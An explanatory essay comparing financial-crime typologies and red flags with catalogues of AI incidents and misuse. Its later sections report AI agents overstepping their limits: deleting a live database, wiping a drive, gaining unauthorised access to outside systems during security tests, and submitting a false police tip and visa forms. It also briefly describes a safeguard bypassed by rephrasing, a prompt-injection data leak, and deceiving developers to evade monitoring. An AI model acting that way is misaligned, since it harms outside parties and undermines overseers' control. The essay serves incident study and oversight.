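# Keeping Catalogues of AI Failures and Misuse Up to Date: Lessons from Financial Crime Typologies

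## What typologies, indicators and AI incident catalogues are

A typology is a description of a recurring method of financial crime, drawn from several similar cases. Regulators, police and banks have exchanged typologies for decades, usually with a list of warning signs, so that a bank in one country can recognise a scheme that investigators first found in another. People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now keep similar records of events in which an AI system caused harm, ways criminals have used AI models, and methods of attacking the models themselves. Any maintained collection of this kind is a catalogue, and each item in it is an entry.

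"Typology" is a long-established term in the fight against money laundering, which means making criminal proceeds look lawful. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money laundering standards, has studied laundering methods and trends since it began, and FATF's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Typologies 2004-2005* uses "typologies" as another name for them. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body modelled on FATF, publishes a typologies report every year. APG (2025) treats a series of arrangements as a typology when criminals carry them out in a similar manner or by the same methods, so a single case does not qualify. That year's report drew on 114 case studies from 18 jurisdictions, and 67 of the cases involved some type of fraud.

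### A laundering example: the funnel account

Suppose a drug-trafficking group holds cash in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis and wants its value in Mexico. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) described one way to do this in its *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014). A cooperative business owner, such as the head of a small produce company in Southern California, opens an account at a bank with branches in many states. Several people then deposit the cash at distant branches, always in amounts under $10,000, because larger deposits would trigger identification and record-keeping rules. Once enough has arrived, an intermediary wires the money to a company that sells goods, and the goods go abroad. Buyers there pay in local currency, and the group ends up with pesos that have a plausible commercial origin.

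FinCEN calls the account in the middle a funnel account. It receives many cash deposits in one region, and the money leaves from another region soon afterwards. FinCEN also noted that some groups move money from several funnel accounts into one consolidated account before withdrawing any. This is a variant, meaning a case that differs in detail but still belongs under the same typology.

The bank sees little of this story beyond indicators, which financial sources also call red flags. These are observable signs that make it more likely that a known method is being used. FinCEN listed several for funnel accounts. Unidentified people pay cash into the produce company's account at branches far from where it trades. A depositor cannot explain what the company does, perhaps because the group has hired a student to carry the money. The company writes cheques to a leather goods business, and the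 handwriting on the payee line does not match the signature.

Each of these has innocent explanations, and FinCEN told banks that no activity is a clear sign of laundering by itself, so they should weigh the flags together and against what they would expect of that customer. AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that both regulates reporting businesses and analyses their reports, gives the same advice about its list of several dozen indicators. The list includes withdrawing a large sum in cash and buying a diamond ring, which many honest people do. An indicator is a reason to look closer. AUSTRAC also warns that no list of indicators is exhaustive.

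### An AI example: the romance scam

The AI counterpart of a typology is a pattern, the general method or failure that several cases share. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published one for scams in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which divides the typical scam into the "ping", a cold contact to catch the target's interest; the "zing", which stirs up emotion; and the "sting", which extracts the money. The company's investigators based this pattern on scam networks it had removed over the previous year or so.

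One of those networks, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The operators used ChatGPT to write adverts, which they targeted at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then took over on the messaging app Telegram, using ChatGPT to translate and draft messages, and pressed each man to complete a series of "missions" that he had to pay for. Finally, they invented a large fee, which they called "the kill", and then blocked him. OpenAI estimated that the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and it could not verify their figures.

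This was misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to do harm. The model worked normally, translating and writing copy as it does for legitimate customers, so the indicators are as ambiguous as those of the funnel account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later case in which the signs included romantic messages from fictitious identities, instructions to keep a conversation secret, images of forged passports and requests for screenshots of transfers as proof of payment. Couples who do not share a language also ask a chatbot to translate endearments, but an account that does so for dozens of strangers and also generates images of passports is more suspicious.

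Other companies have met similar schemes. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, listed a romance scam bot among its own case studies.

### Failures, misuse and incidents

An AI failure, unlike misuse, does not require anyone to intend harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers three months of new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and separates failures from misuse. Among the failures, a coding agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools) reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in its test environment. Another reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a temporary folder. Among the misuse cases, someone reportedly got around Claude's safeguards and used it to help steal Mexican government data. Defenders need to respond to the two differently. Banning an account ends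 a scammer's access, at least for a while, but banning the user whose drive was erased would not fix the problem.

Some cases sit on the border, and Atherton files those by their main character, as ordinary work gone wrong or as abuse.

Both kinds count as incidents, a word whose meaning is less settled. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether near harms count. The AI Incident Database accepts them. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, requires that harm has occurred, and its monitor files plausible future harms separately as "hazards". In one event from Atherton's batch, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert prompted staff to start fluids that could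 have hurt a dialysis patient, and a clinician stepped in. This event is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, but not under the OECD's if the patient came to no harm.

A technique is one step in an attacker's method, such as corrupting a model's training data. Security catalogues give each technique its own identifier. A technique is smaller than a pattern, which may include many techniques. A taxonomy is the set of categories a catalogue uses to sort its entries, along with the rules for applying them. Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by harm, so the same incident can properly be classified under several taxonomies.

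### From case to feedback

A catalogue entry protects people only once someone acts on it. The work of getting from writing an entry to acting on it goes from case to pattern, indicator, detector, alert and feedback.

The funnel account example covers every link in the chain. The cases came to FinCEN from law enforcement and from suspicious activity reports, the American name for the suspicious transaction reports that banks must file when they suspect financial crime. FinCEN described the common method and drew up the indicators. A bank can turn these into a detector, for instance a rule that flags any account with repeated small cash deposits far from home and a wire transfer within days. When the produce company triggers the rule, the bank gets an alert, and an analyst decides whether the suspicion is strong enough to report. FinCEN also asked banks to write the words "Funnel Account"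 in such reports, which lets the agency find every report on the method and see how it is changing. Information should also flow back to the banks. According to the Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units*, the FATF standards require the authorities to give feedback to the businesses that report to them.

FinCEN (2025) still used this format in an advisory on Chinese money laundering networks that serve Mexican cartels. The advisory gives typologies first, then red flags, then a reminder of the duty to report.

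AI companies follow a shorter version of the chain. In the later Cambodian case, OpenAI investigated a lead from WhatsApp, recognised the ping, zing and sting, banned the accounts and passed indicators to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise reports that the company uses its findings to strengthen its safeguards. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and Anthropic said it was applying that lesson in new safeguards and in training.

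In finance, a public agency usually writes the typology and thousands of private firms build the detectors. An AI company often does both for its own platform, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Some cases also come from people rather than detectors. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### The institutions and the main catalogues

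On the financial side, FATF issues one set of standards. FATF and nine regional bodies, including the Asia/Pacific Group and the Caribbean's CFATF, form a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, by FATF's count in 2025. The regional bodies evaluate how well their members comply with the standards, as CFATF's *Global Network* explains. Each country also has a financial intelligence unit, such as FinCEN or AUSTRAC, which receives suspicious transaction reports, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. The Egmont Group is the units' international association. Some countries place their unit inside the police or the judiciary, and others set up a separate administrative agency, which the Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* likens to a buffer between banks and law enforcement.

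The AI side has grown up without a FATF. Five of its best-known projects deal with events and risks:

- The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what qualifies. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it on the model of accident records in transport.
- The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor works from news coverage. An AI-generated note on each OECD entry explains why the event counts as an incident or a hazard.
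- AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a public repository that also accepts outside submissions. It includes events that could have caused harm.
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts two related projects. Its AI Risk Repository organises risks by cause and by domain. Its tracker, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes it, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports along five taxonomies. The tracker therefore inherits whatever that database has missed.

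Security specialists keep catalogues of methods instead. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a knowledge base of how attackers behave inside ordinary computer systems. MITRE's newer ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available sources and judges ATLAS better suited to operational use than general guidance is, because defenders can feed it directly into their existing threat intelligence. OWASP, a foundation known for its top-ten lists of software security risks, has published a guide to attacks on AI and a separate list of risks for AI agents.

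AI companies' threat reports are the closest thing in AI to a typologies report, with named cases, a description of the method and often a set of indicators. They are also the most selective. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and do not represent typical misuse, so the reports shouldn't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

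Financial crime typologies and reports of AI misuse are closely comparable, and sometimes they describe the same criminals. APG devoted its 2025 project to the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where gangs lure workers with advertisements promising high salaries and flights, then force them to defraud strangers. OpenAI found accounts in the Cambodian network generating similar advertisements, which offered flights, meals and visas, as well as records of workers' debts and fines. A bank may see only the victim's payment, while the AI company sees the conversation that led to it and has to guess at the payment.

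Money launderers and people who misuse AI also deliberately adapt to controls. Mexico restricted deposits of US cash in June 2010, and within two years FinCEN had issued two advisories on the rise of funnel accounts. APG describes crime moving to places with weaker controls as others tighten theirs. People misusing AI can adapt much faster. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer detected it.

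AI failures do not usually change to evade published indicators, as laundering methods do. The agent that deleted a live database was not trying to avoid detection, and publishing the case does not teach it to hide the next one. Failures change when developers release new models or give them new tools. A chatbot that can only produce text cannot wipe a drive, so that failure became possible only when developers gave models access to files. A catalogue of failures therefore has to follow product releases as closely as a catalogue of laundering follows criminals. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, makes such deception a reportable event where it materially raises catastrophic risk.

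The law is the other large difference. A bank has to monitor its customers' transactions, and suspicion alone can oblige it to report. Duties on AI developers are newer and cover much less. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all tie their duties to narrow classes of serious event, and that none of them defines "incident" in general. Most of the public record therefore depends on journalists, volunteers and voluntary disclosure. The AI Incident Database credits 902 new incidents to its lead editor and 156 to "Anonymous", the next entry on its list of contributors. When a model writes the messages for an ordinary romance scam, the American bank that handles the money may well have to file a report, but California does not require one from the model's developer because the scam fits none of the state's reporting categories.

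## How financial crime typologies are written and revised

A typologies report begins with the cases that governments are willing to share. For its 2025 report, APG received case studies from 17 of its 41 active members and from one observer jurisdiction. All but two of those members are in Asia. Members can also send research, news of enforcement action and observations on local trends. APG describes the published cases as a small part of the region's law enforcement work, since many others are too sensitive to publish or are still under investigation or in court.

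### The yearly round

Before publication, APG removes the names of suspects, companies and countries other than the one that supplied the case. In one case from Indonesia, "Person A", a self-employed woman from Batam, supplied workers to "Group X" in "Jurisdiction Y". She sent 19 people there in 2022, telling them they would sell bitcoin by telephone, and received about $53,200. A court convicted her of human trafficking. Removing the names protects investigations, but because each case uses its own letters, outside readers cannot tell whether two countries have described the same recruiter or the same scam compound.

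APG arranges most of the cases by the country that supplied them, so a reader looking for one method has to use the keywords and index. APG also counts how often each theme occurs. Of the 114 cases, 63 involved financial institutions, 37 involved cash and 13 involved virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. In 40 cases someone laundered money for another person, and in ten the offenders laundered their own. The totals cover only the cases that 18 governments chose to submit, so they do not show that laundering with cash is about three times as common as laundering with cryptocurrency.

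A yearly report gives members a regular occasion to report changes. APG's format has one part for emerging, continuing and declining trends, and another for the effects of new laws and enforcement. Nine jurisdictions contributed to the part on trends in the 2025 report. Their observations mostly concern 2024, and the report came out in November 2025, so a method may be nearly two years old when a bank first reads about it there.

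APG's secretariat compiles and issues the report, but its stated methodology includes no separate test of the cases or their warning signs. Readers therefore have to trust the agencies that investigated the cases.

### Project teams

It is hard to study one method in depth using only the material that members choose to send in. In early 2004 the Plenary, the meeting in which FATF's members take decisions, set up a Working Group on Typologies to give the work more focus. Each project team then took one subject. Their first report, for 2004-2005, has chapters on informal money transfer systems, the insurance sector, human trafficking and illegal migration, and general trends and indicators. The teams drew on experts from several countries and from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's counterpart to APG. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the international association of insurance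 supervisors also contributed. FATF has published studies of single subjects ever since, and the Plenary approves them.

APG now does both. Its project on scam compounds began in early 2025 with a team of 24 people from ten member jurisdictions, one observer jurisdiction and one observer organisation. Indonesia and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime led the team jointly. APG chose a crime its members already regarded as a serious problem. The team reviewed the literature, collected more than 160 questionnaire responses from public bodies and private firms, and interviewed companies that trace cryptocurrency. It then discussed the subject with members at the annual meeting and again at a workshop.

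This approach can reveal patterns that are rarely visible in a single case. The team identified four sources of income for a compound. Gangs make money from the scams themselves, charge trafficked workers for their own travel and keep, and demand ransoms of roughly $3,000 to $20,000 for their release. They also defraud earlier victims again by posing as agents who have recovered the lost money and will return it for a fee. The team found that recruitment was changing too. Gangs used to look for graduates who spoke several languages, but AI translation has made language skills less important and computer skills more important. A warning sign based on the old profile of a recruit would already be getting less useful.

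### One revision in detail

Canada's indicators of human trafficking are an example of a typology that an agency has revisited. Project Protect, a partnership that the Bank of Montreal leads with support from police, began in 2016 and aims to find trafficking for sexual exploitation through the money it produces. FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit, supports the project and writes the indicators. It issues alerts with such indicators for methods that are new, have returned, or are long-standing and still hard to deal with.

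FINTRAC's *Indicators* (December 2016) lists 39 indicators in four groups: types of transaction, patterns of account activity, context, and knowledge of the client. The indicators include short hotel stays in several cities, cash deposits between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and frequent small payments for online adverts. FINTRAC compiled the list from its own intelligence and its work with banks and police. It did not say how many cases any one indicator was based on.

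FINTRAC's *Updated Indicators* (2021), published that July, drew on more evidence. Analysts examined about 100,000 transactions from trafficking-related disclosures dated 2018 to 2020. Disclosures are the files of financial intelligence that the agency passes to police and security agencies. The analysts found three business models, with some overlap. Traffickers exploited nearly all the victims in the sample in hotels and other short-stay places. Some traffickers used private homes, and some used storefront businesses such as massage parlours.

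The three models produced different financial records. Traffickers who used hotels paid for parking, gambled at online casinos late at night and spent heavily on cars, jewellery and restaurants. Those who used private homes might pay rent on several flats in the same month, or property tax to more than one municipality. The storefront businesses received a lot of money through payment processors. Their operators were mostly women over 40, many working with a husband or partner, while traffickers in the whole sample were mostly men aged 24 to 36.

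FINTRAC kept all 39 of the old indicators, reprinting them in an appendix with hardly a change beyond spelling and punctuation. It then added 58 new ones. Of these, 42 apply generally and the other 16 concern private homes, storefront businesses or victims from abroad. The changes are easiest to see side by side:

| Subject | Indicator in 2016 | Addition in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual currency | Frequent purchases in multiples of small sums, such as $3, $12 or $24 | Frequent transfers to an exchange, especially after email transfers from several people |
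| Hotels | Short stays, or stays in several cities within a short time | Cash deposits in the same places as the hotel bookings |
| Food | Frequent cheap purchases of fast food | Frequent orders for delivery, often on the same day |
| Gambling | None | Frequent payments to online casinos, especially after email transfers from several people |
| Prepaid cards | None | A card whose only income is transfers from another prepaid card |

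Some additions follow a change in behaviour. FINTRAC saw a significant increase in online casino transactions in 2019 and 2020, and saw no in-person casino transactions after early 2020, very probably because of pandemic restrictions. The virtual currency entries seem to describe two different activities. The small sums in the 2016 indicator are the same as those FINTRAC gave for online adverts, which suggests that people were buying bitcoin to pay for advertising. By 2021, FINTRAC was describing people who collected money from several senders and moved it straight into cryptocurrency.

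FINTRAC kept all the 2016 indicators and wrote that they remained relevant, but it gave no figures on how often each appeared in the new sample. The list therefore grew from 39 indicators to 97, which gives banks more to check but does not by itself help them catch more traffickers.

The general list also omits some of the most useful findings from the analysis. FINTRAC saw the luxury spending among traffickers, mostly those who used hotels, and not among victims. Payments for collect calls from jail came only from victims in the hotel group. Both indicators appear in the list without that explanation, so an analyst who goes straight to the bullet points learns that spending at expensive restaurants is a warning sign, but not that it applies to traffickers rather than victims.

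FINTRAC's disclosures depend heavily on what banks report, and banks already had the 2016 list before the sample began. Traffickers who moved money in ways the list did not cover were therefore less likely to appear in the data. The same problem would affect any catalogue whose editors revise it from their own results. FINTRAC also counted people as traffickers or victims when it had only assessed them as possible ones. It did not compare them with ordinary customers, so its analysis can show that suspected traffickers often pay for parking, but not how much more often than other people do.

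### Methods with only a few cases

APG's definition of a typology requires a series of similar cases. A new method may do a lot of damage before such a series exists, and for that stage FATF has the horizon scan, a study of threats that are still taking shape. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) is a horizon scan that grew out of a roundtable at FATF's June 2025 meetings, where police and other agencies described what they had begun to see.

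The half on deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio that imitate real people) describes actual cases. In one, criminals staged a video conference with imitations of a firm's senior executives and got its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. In another, criminals produced a fake news broadcast, with well-known presenters, about the stock market launch of a fraudulent company. Banks, cryptocurrency firms and members of the public reported parts of that scheme, and the country's financial intelligence unit pieced the reports together.

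The other half is more speculative. FATF lists what it calls "known-unknowns", such as software that learns to imitate the payment habits of honest customers, and AI agents that run a whole laundering operation with little supervision. It then sets out four scenarios. In the simplest, criminals use AI to generate invoices and other paperwork for services that nobody provided, so that the payments look like ordinary business. The others involve agents that make many tiny transactions, agents that recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts, and an AI that advises on evading sanctions.

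FATF says that several of the scenarios come from real cases, but it does not say which. This is a serious omission, because a bank would reasonably spend more on countering a method that police have met than one that a working group has imagined. A catalogue can include both kinds if it labels them.

The indicators that FATF passes on from national units are more practical. They include quick transfers to newly opened accounts, withdrawals straight after a deposit, and several supposedly separate customers using the same device. None of these requires the bank to recognise a deepfake. Canada's 2016 alert already listed deposits followed rapidly by withdrawals. Someone who steals money with a new tool still has to get it out of the account, so old indicators may catch some new methods, at least until criminals learn to avoid them. FATF warns that criminals could train AI on typology reports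 to do this.

Records of earlier cases can help in the same way. One bank had doubts about a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that their background closely resembled one in a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer, so the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

### A legal duty to publish

FATF and APG choose their own timetables, but the US Congress set one for FinCEN. Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which Congress passed on 1 January 2021, requires FinCEN to publish information on threat patterns and trends at least twice a year. According to the National Law Review, the publications should include typologies of emerging threats and meaningful information for banks about the use and value of the reports they file.

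FinCEN has met this duty for most of the period, with lapses. Its *Financial Trend Analyses* lists, with dates, what it has issued under the section. The earliest report, on ransomware, came out on 15 October 2021, and the next one on that subject on 1 November 2022. Those dates are more than a year apart, so even with a report on another subject in between, at least one gap exceeded six months. From then until the end of 2025, FinCEN published at least one new analysis in every half-year, including four in 2025. Between 4 December 2025 and late June 2026, it added only a Spanish translation of an existing report.

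FinCEN describes section 6206 more loosely, as a requirement to publish "periodically", both in its list and in its review of the 2025 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* records that some members of Congress have been following the agency's progress with the Act, which set many other deadlines as well.

The number of publications is also a poor measure of how current they are. The first ransomware report covered January to June 2021 and appeared less than four months later. But FinCEN didn't publish its analysis of identity-related crime in 2021 until January 2024, and its analysis of cryptocurrency in child exploitation and trafficking, which used data from 2020 and 2021, appeared a month later. Readers can learn a good deal about how criminals operate from two-year-old data, but it is hard to call the threats in it emerging.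 A duty to publish a fixed number of reports would serve banks better if it also limited the age of the data.

### What 105 reports have in common

Because so many bodies publish typologies, the same methods appear repeatedly in different forms. *Motivating a standardised approach to financial intelligence* (Akartuna, Johnson and Thornton, 2024) reviews 105 typologies reports from 2002 to 2021 to summarise the literature as a whole. FATF wrote 38 of them, seven regional bodies wrote 58, and the Australian agency AUSTRAC wrote nine.

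The researchers coded each report for the people and organisations involved, the "value instruments" such as cash or gold used to move the money, and the risk indicators. They sorted the laundering into three levels, from broad typologies through methods to specific techniques. They put ways of making the laundering harder to trace into a separate set with the same three levels. The 105 reports yielded 16 typologies, more than 200 kinds of actor, more than 200 value instruments and 2,565 indicators.

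Sixteen is few for two decades of work, which suggests that many reports describe familiar methods from a new angle. The issuing bodies do not agree on what a report should be about. A report may cover an asset, a financial process, a crime such as corruption, or a business such as casinos or football, and the researchers classified 32 reports only by the period they cover. A bank researching the proceeds of human trafficking would find five reports from four bodies.

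The number of indicators varies just as much. Akartuna and colleagues retrieved 155 from FATF's 2010 study of money transfer and currency exchange businesses, and none from several of its other reports. They found 97 in APG's yearly report for 2002 and none in the next one. They also recorded none for a 2021 FATF publication with "Risk Indicators" in its title, so the counts cannot simply be the number of indicators each publication lists.

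They propose a standard way of reporting that cuts across typologies, so that agencies in different countries can share and combine what they know. If every report recorded actors, instruments and indicators in the same fields, an analyst could look up everything known about prepaid cards without reading the reports on trafficking, drugs and gambling. In a companion study, *A holistic network analysis of the money laundering threat landscape* (2024), they analysed 793 laundering activities from the review as a network. They criticised the "compartmentalised reports" that remain standard practice and called for typologies with a stronger empirical basis. They also saw a possible advantage in pushing criminals towards schemes that are easier to detect.

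There is a strong case that a common format would make sharing easier. It is less certain that it would help banks detect more crime, because the researchers coded what the reports contain and did not test how well anyone could use them. A standard form would make weak indicators easier to find, but it would not improve them.

### Fraud methods with identifiers

A more standardised format has since come from computer security. In April 2026 MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, released its Fight Fraud Framework, or F3. At the launch, MITRE (2026) put the cost of financial fraud to banks in 2024 at $13.7 billion. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that the framework is needed because fraud analysts and cyber defenders see different parts of an incident, and neither can put the whole together alone. For instance,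 a security team might know about the stolen password, while the fraud team knows only about the strange payment.

Competing banks, among them Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Standard Chartered, had to pool their experience to build it. They needed a neutral party to hold the data, and MITRE says they trusted it with this role because it is a non-profit. The team also merged four earlier schemes, including one from the payments company Stripe and one from American retailers.

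*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) divides a fraud into tactics, which are the criminal's immediate goals, and techniques, which are the ways of reaching them. It lists seven tactics, from reconnaissance to monetization, when the criminal turns stolen assets into usable money. The tactic "Resource Development", for example, includes the technique "Create Fake Materials", which has the sub-techniques "Fake Documents" and "Fake Website". F3 identifies each technique by its ATT&CK number if it has one, and otherwise by the letter F and four digits. Canada's 97 indicators have no numbers, so a bank that wants to record which of its controls covers which indicator has to number them itself.

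The team applies four principles when deciding what to include. The bank must be able to see the technique's effects during the incident, and the incident must involve some digital method. An entry must describe what the criminal does, so it can cover a way of using a piece of malware but not the malware itself. Different ways of doing the same basic thing become sub-techniques. The team also includes only behaviour from real incidents, which would exclude any FATF scenario that nobody has yet observed.

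When a new behaviour appears, the editors can add a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry. They consider how similar the behaviour is to existing entries and whether users would describe it or defend against it differently. For example, if criminals start generating false invoices with AI, the invoices belong under the existing entry for fake documents as long as banks can catch them with the same checks as before. If those checks stop working, there is a reason for a new entry. Bergeron and colleagues admit that the process depends as much on judgement as on method.

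Each F3 entry has a version number, which starts at 1.0. A change of name or scope raises the first number, while a new example or a better description raises the second. MITRE keeps the earlier releases, so a bank can see which entries have changed since it last updated its controls, and roughly how much. The published rules do not include a procedure for retiring techniques that criminals have abandoned. If F3 only grows, it could end up with the same problem as the Canadian list.

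F3 also has a narrower scope than a typologies report. The first release covers only fraud as banks see it and excludes purely physical or paper-based schemes. The funnel account, in which couriers deposit cash at distant branches, would probably not qualify.

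## How AI incidents and misuse cases are collected and counted

Banks have to send suspicious transaction reports to a financial intelligence unit, so the people who write typologies have a steady supply of cases. Editors of AI catalogues have no comparable supply and rely mostly on what journalists publish, members of the public submit and AI companies choose to disclose. A few laws have begun to require reports. Each source leaves out different events, which limits what anyone can learn from counting the entries.

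### News and public submissions

News coverage gives the public databases their breadth. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, value it for covering many kinds of harm in detail, but point out that databases built on news capture only a fraction of AI harms. These databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harms. A coding agent that wipes a company's database is newsworthy, but a screening tool that slightly lowers the chances of thousands of job applicants may never be reported, because no single applicant can tell that it happened.

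Records of near misses are also scarce. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no widely used system for doing so. Reporters are unlikely to hear about, for example, an agent that almost deleted a database.

Even good press coverage of an incident often leaves out the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent that leaks private data after reading malicious instructions hidden in its input. To find out why the agent followed those instructions, an investigator would want its activity log, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), its standing instructions and details of its tools. Developers and their customers hold these records but rarely publish them, partly because they may contain users' private information. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend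 that companies keep the records and give them to investigators on request.

### Developers' own investigations

AI companies hold the transcripts, so they can find misuse that no journalist would. Anthropic, however, picks the cases in its threat reports for their novelty and warns that they are not typical misuse. The latest report, published on 10 September 2026, has 37 pages on cyber operations, 40 on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, whereas more than half the cases in APG's 2025 typologies report involved fraud. The short fraud section does not mean that few people use Claude for fraud. Other investigators would learn little from an ordinary romance scam, so it is unlikely to appear in a report about new kinds of misuse.

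Anthropic's staff have also published a larger set of cases, with a different bias. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts they knew enough about to match the methods used to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This made the sample more likely to miss attackers who asked for one innocent-looking piece of code at a time. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are doing more dangerous things, and they saw more requests for help inside already breached networks. They accept that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

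A company can search for misuse only on its own platform. If someone downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public, and runs it on their own computer, the developer receives no transcript.

Developers can also miss failures in the records they have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company disclosed three on 30 July, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

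Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search is far more convincing than the original, but the company ran it only because it had happened to find a case it had missed.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

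On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the tip had been marked as spam and had not reached the police, who later found it in the site's records.

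CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event, and most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the incident during those months, so journalists could not have reported it and members of the public could not have submitted it to a database.

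Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that in other cases agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load.

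Withholding names, as APG does with "Person A", makes it hard for a catalogue's editors to tell whether two accounts describe the same incident. An editor might mistakenly count a news story about the Philadelphia police and a company's account of an unnamed agency as two incidents.

### Reports that the law requires

Compulsory reporting should in principle fill some of these gaps, because it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to publish or a journalist's interest. But the three best-known reporting laws cover only a small part of what goes wrong.

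The EU's AI Act has two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most advanced models. RAISE now uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An earlier version set a much higher threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

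| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception |
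| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |

The definitions and most of the deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues. The deception clause is the only trigger that applies before anyone is harmed. It covers models that deceive their own developers, except in tests designed to provoke the deception.

The laws are at different stages in December 2026. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and that RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report. In the EU, Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

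The Philadelphia tip does not appear to meet any of these triggers, since it injured nobody, damaged nothing and was not an attempt to deceive Anthropic. The public knows about it because the company and the police chose to disclose it. Cross reports that a White House task force has since told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". The demand could cover many more events than the state laws do, but it is not a statutory duty.

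Even a broader law would not by itself have produced an earlier report, because in both the EU and California the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. A developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

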